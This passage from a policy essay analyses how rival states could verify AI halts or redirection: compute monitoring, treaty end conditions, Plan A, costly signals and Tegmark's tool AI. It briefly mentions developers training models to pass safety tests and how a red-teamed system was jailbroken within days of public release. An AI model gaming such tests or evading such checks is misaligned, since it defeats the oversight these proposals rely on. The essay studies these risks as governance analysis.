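Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training a new one. One approach is to keep a fixed copy of an approved model, log its inputs and rerun a sample of its answers elsewhere. If the results match and the log accounts for nearly all the computing time, little time is left for secret training. According to Barnett, this kind of monitoring has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it can withstand attacks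 by a state.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander, estimates that suitable technology would take one or two years to prepare. That may be realistic for a working device, but proving that a government can't defeat it could take longer, since the government would physically control the data centre and have plenty of time to look for weaknesses. Other parts also remain unfinished. The further work suggested in *Plan A* includes equipment that would restrict existing chips to running models, and IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre.

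Without any new technology, a country could disconnect its chips and let its rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would verify a complete shutdown of known chips, but it would also end all the useful work those chips were doing. Each exception, whether for medical research or for customers of existing chatbots, requires inspectors to know more about how people are using the chips. Redirection is therefore harder to verify than a complete shutdown, because it depends almost entirely on distinguishing between uses.

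### More efficient training

A compute limit becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

To keep capability at the level that $10^{24}$ operations can achieve today, governments would have to lower the limit to $10^{22}$ after about four years at the slow rate, or after less than 14 months at the fast rate. By then, 16 chips in an unmarked office could produce a prohibited model in a week, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more capable general AI. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Such checks would reveal less if AI systems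 did most of the research.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, even one below what labs commonly use, because data and algorithms would still improve. A compute limit would therefore slow development, and would halt it only if combined with the research ban, which is much harder to police.

Waiting until a model is plainly dangerous would make a halt harder to verify. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A treaty made after a dangerous model exists would require monitoring even small clusters, and governments have no reliable test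 for whether such a model is about to be built.

### What would start and end an agreement

The proposals differ most in how they would end.

| Proposal | Aim | What starts it | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Ban superintelligence | Not specified | Open-ended | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Halt progress in general AI | US-Chinese agreement, reached in stages | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |
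| Finke's recommendation | Limit training compute | Agreement between NATO members and China | Five years, with a possible two more | Conditions that a new organisation proposes and members accept |
| Plan A | Slow AI while researchers solve alignment | American alarm in the late 2020s, then a deal with China | Until about 2040 | Great confidence that AI is aligned |

Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, germ warfare and the environment, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. For an AI treaty, a fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safe, and labs could spend the time preparing to speed up development once the treaty ends. Progress in safety is a better measure of the danger, but experts would argue about whether there had been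 enough.

Finke proposes starting with a five-year limit and creating an organisation to work out the conditions in the meantime. Members could leave with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

The notice period seems short as protection against a member that leaves, because that country would already have its chips installed and could resume large training runs the day its notice expired. The five-year deadline is also weak because an extension requires agreement, so a government that wanted to race again could reject every proposed condition until the deadline passed.

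The AI Futures Project published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. The project's researchers say people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, and find existing chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. Companies then keep developing more capable models below a ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI as capable as the best human experts, and use it under heavy guard to solve alignment.

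The plan is deliberately faster than MIRI's. Alexander explains that an agreement might collapse if it lasted too long, and that better technology would make cheating easier. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* mentions a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S, as the alternative. In the discussion under the announcement, *AI 2040*, a member of the AI Futures Project team writes that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

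The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the world had ten million advanced chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be 150,000, more than Barnett thinks a frontier training run needs. The project calculates that a secret programme with the missing chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that members of the team had different intuitions. Since the schedule depends on this estimate, outsiders should test it before a government relies on it.

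Plan A would also make AI research public. The subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice* gives a good reason: people could find out "what's scary and stop doing that". Publication would also help anyone who wanted to steer AI by showing them what labs were working on. But a reader of the announcement objects that sharing ideas also speeds up the discovery of algorithms that need little compute. The reader would rather restrict publication and station Chinese and American officials in each other's labs. Another reader replies that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. Openness makes it easier to check what a rival is doing now, but it may also increase what the rival could gain by cheating later.

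It is also unclear who would decide when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the agreement for having no actual decision procedures. Inspectors can report that a model has reached a certain score, but the two governments still have to agree on whether a model with that score is safe.

### What a rival could see of a change of direction

Barnett argues that steering AI would take largely the same infrastructure as halting it, because a government must be able to monitor training to know whether a lab is using required safety methods. A government could manage with less if it accepted much less certainty, for example by relying on lawsuits or companies' own reports. Between rivals, steering may require even more than Barnett suggests, because chip registers and power meters can measure how much computing a country does but not what it is for.

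If the United States and China each promised to raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, compliant and non-compliant data centres would look the same from outside. Chinese intelligence could count American safety papers and job advertisements, but a lab can publish many papers using little compute. Even inspectors with access to the records would find much of the work hard to classify. Training an agent to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A lab could raise its official safety share by 20 percentage points by relabelling such projects, even if it declared all its chips.

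Governments could reduce the ambiguity by reserving certain chips for certain kinds of work. Thayer proposes that a lab devote three quarters of its chips to customers. Inspectors could check most of this if governments fitted those chips with equipment that let them run only finished models. But a finished model can also write code and design experiments for its successor, so inspectors would have to know who was using it and why. To find out, they would have to read customers' requests or trust software to sort them.

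If both countries instead banned one kind of system, such as models whose reasoning people can't read, each could test the other's public models but not the ones kept for internal use. A provision in MIRI's draft treaty might help. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, and governments could approve only methods that keep reasoning readable. This would steer research directly, but inspectors would have to see training code that labs consider among their most valuable secrets.

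Bans on military uses would be even harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons faces severe political challenges. A drone can also receive new software after inspectors leave.

A common testing standard looks easier to verify because two countries can run the same test and compare scores, but they would still need to know that the model they tested was the one in use and that its developer hadn't trained it to pass. Even an honest pass may be weak evidence that a model is safe. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened it to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

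### What a country can show without a treaty

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could act alone to reassure rivals. By restraint they mean not using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A country could show such restraint while developing AI as fast as possible, so their proposal redirects the use of AI without slowing its development.

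The main proposed tool is the costly signal, an action whose consequences a government would be unwilling to accept unless it meant what it was signaling. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose credibility by breaking the promise. The United States could also write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave. Rivals could read those documents, but they couldn't tell whether a classified military model followed them.

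Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt such signals. If AI made the United States overwhelmingly powerful, a sacrifice that seems large today might become trivial, so an aggressive government could act restrained until it had that power. A sincere government might also change its mind or lose an election. They have more hope for what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible to attack rivals in this way, but the strongest versions depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

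They argue that rivals might not need complete reassurance. A Chinese leader who doubts that AI can defeat a nuclear power, or that Washington would try, might need only a little more confidence to decide against a preventive attack. This is plausible, and suggests that imperfect evidence is worth giving. Such evidence would do less to support a mutual limit on AI, because a country that slows down needs to know what its rival is doing now as well as what it intends.

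Labs can demonstrate some safety work directly. If an American lab gives China a working method for detecting deception in AI models, Chinese researchers can try it on their own systems without having to believe anything the lab says about its budget. Anyone can also check that published repairs to widely used software work. But neither check shows how many chips the lab devotes to capability research.

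### Whether self-interest can replace inspection

Supporters of redirection reply that each country benefits from making its own AI safer, so it has little reason to cheat. This held in the hypothetical contest between two evenly matched states, as long as a state that redirected still had at least a 29 percent chance of beating one that kept racing.

If redirecting slows a state down more, the reply fails. Suppose the careful state's chance of winning falls to 20 percent. When both states redirect, each can expect a payoff of 1.5. A state that secretly races gets 2.3, and the state it deceives gets −2.8. If discovery leads both to race, a cheater that is caught gets −2, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 19 percent. That isn't a demanding standard for finding a hidden data centre, but it may be quite demanding for checking a safety share,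 because a state can cheat by mislabelling other research as safety research.

The table applies this reasoning to specific measures.

| Measure | What a rival can check | Does a cheater gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Very little | No, because it exposes its own secrets |
| Making agents stay within instructions | Public products | Usually not, because its own users suffer |
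| Repairing flaws in shared software | The repairs | No, unless it is saving a flaw for an attack |
| A safety share taken from customers | Total compute, not its use | It earns more revenue but gains little speed |
| A safety share taken from capability research | Total compute, not its use | Yes, it develops AI faster |
| A ban on unreadable reasoning | Public models | Yes, if such models are more capable |
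| Tests that can block a model | Scores, if it gives access | Yes, it avoids delay |
| A wait before using new models for research | Almost nothing without access to the lab | Yes, its research speeds up sooner |

Each country has its own reasons to take the first three measures whether or not its rival does, so an agreement adds less to them. It could still spread good methods and help companies that don't know what to do. A country would abandon the measures that would most change the course of the race if it thought nobody was checking. Verifying them requires inspectors inside labs, or a team like METR's embedded evaluators, with the authority to report to a foreign government.

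A country that gains from its own safety work may still do too little of it, because countries, like labs, don't bear all the harm their AI could cause. Under an agreement, governments could commit to more safety work than each would choose alone, but each would be tempted to skip the extra work.

Countries may be much more tempted to break a halt than a redirection agreement, since a cheater could end up with the only superintelligence. But a large violation of a halt may also be easier to notice, because it needs chips, electricity and skilled people. So redirection needs less verification than a halt only when it demands little of the countries that agree to it.

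### Controllable tools without superhuman AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to combine a halt with a change of direction. Under his plan, the United States and China would forgo general AI that nobody can control but keep building increasingly powerful "tool AI," so medicine, science and industry would still benefit.

Tegmark believes self-interest could support this arrangement. If nobody can control superhuman AI, a country that builds it destroys itself along with its rival, so each should forbid it at home for its own protection. This reasoning is sound for a government that shares his view of the danger, but a government that trusted its own scientists to keep control would have reason to continue in secret.

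The boundary is also hard to define. Tegmark defines a tool as something people can control, whereas many people would take the word to mean something that acts only when asked. Developers would have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee before release, much as makers of aircraft and medicines have to prove that their products are safe. Critics say this definition merely renames safe AI. They also point out that a perfectly obedient assistant could write the code for an uncontrollable system if someone asked. Tegmark replies that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones, but regulators would then have to decide which limits to require.

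Finke describes a 2023 proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned and attach a mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements. If this worked, it would make international checks much easier, because a computer can verify a proof without anyone trusting the developer who found it. But it would not reveal models that a country had not declared. Finke also notes that many AI developers consider provably safe systems intractable.

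Without proofs, inspectors would have to judge systems by their purpose. That is fairly easy for the self-driving cars that Scher and colleagues would exempt from their treaty, but much harder for the coding agents that labs both sell and use to build new models. A company could also sell a limited assistant and remove the limits for its own staff. Inspectors who watched only the training would miss this, because the difference would lie in the software around the model and the instructions people gave it.

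Regulators could avoid some of these judgments by banning all large training runs except those for clearly narrow purposes, though they would sometimes ban a harmless large model and allow a dangerous small one. To enforce the rule, they would need to find the chips, monitor data centres and restrict research into more efficient general AI, much as they would under MIRI's draft treaty.
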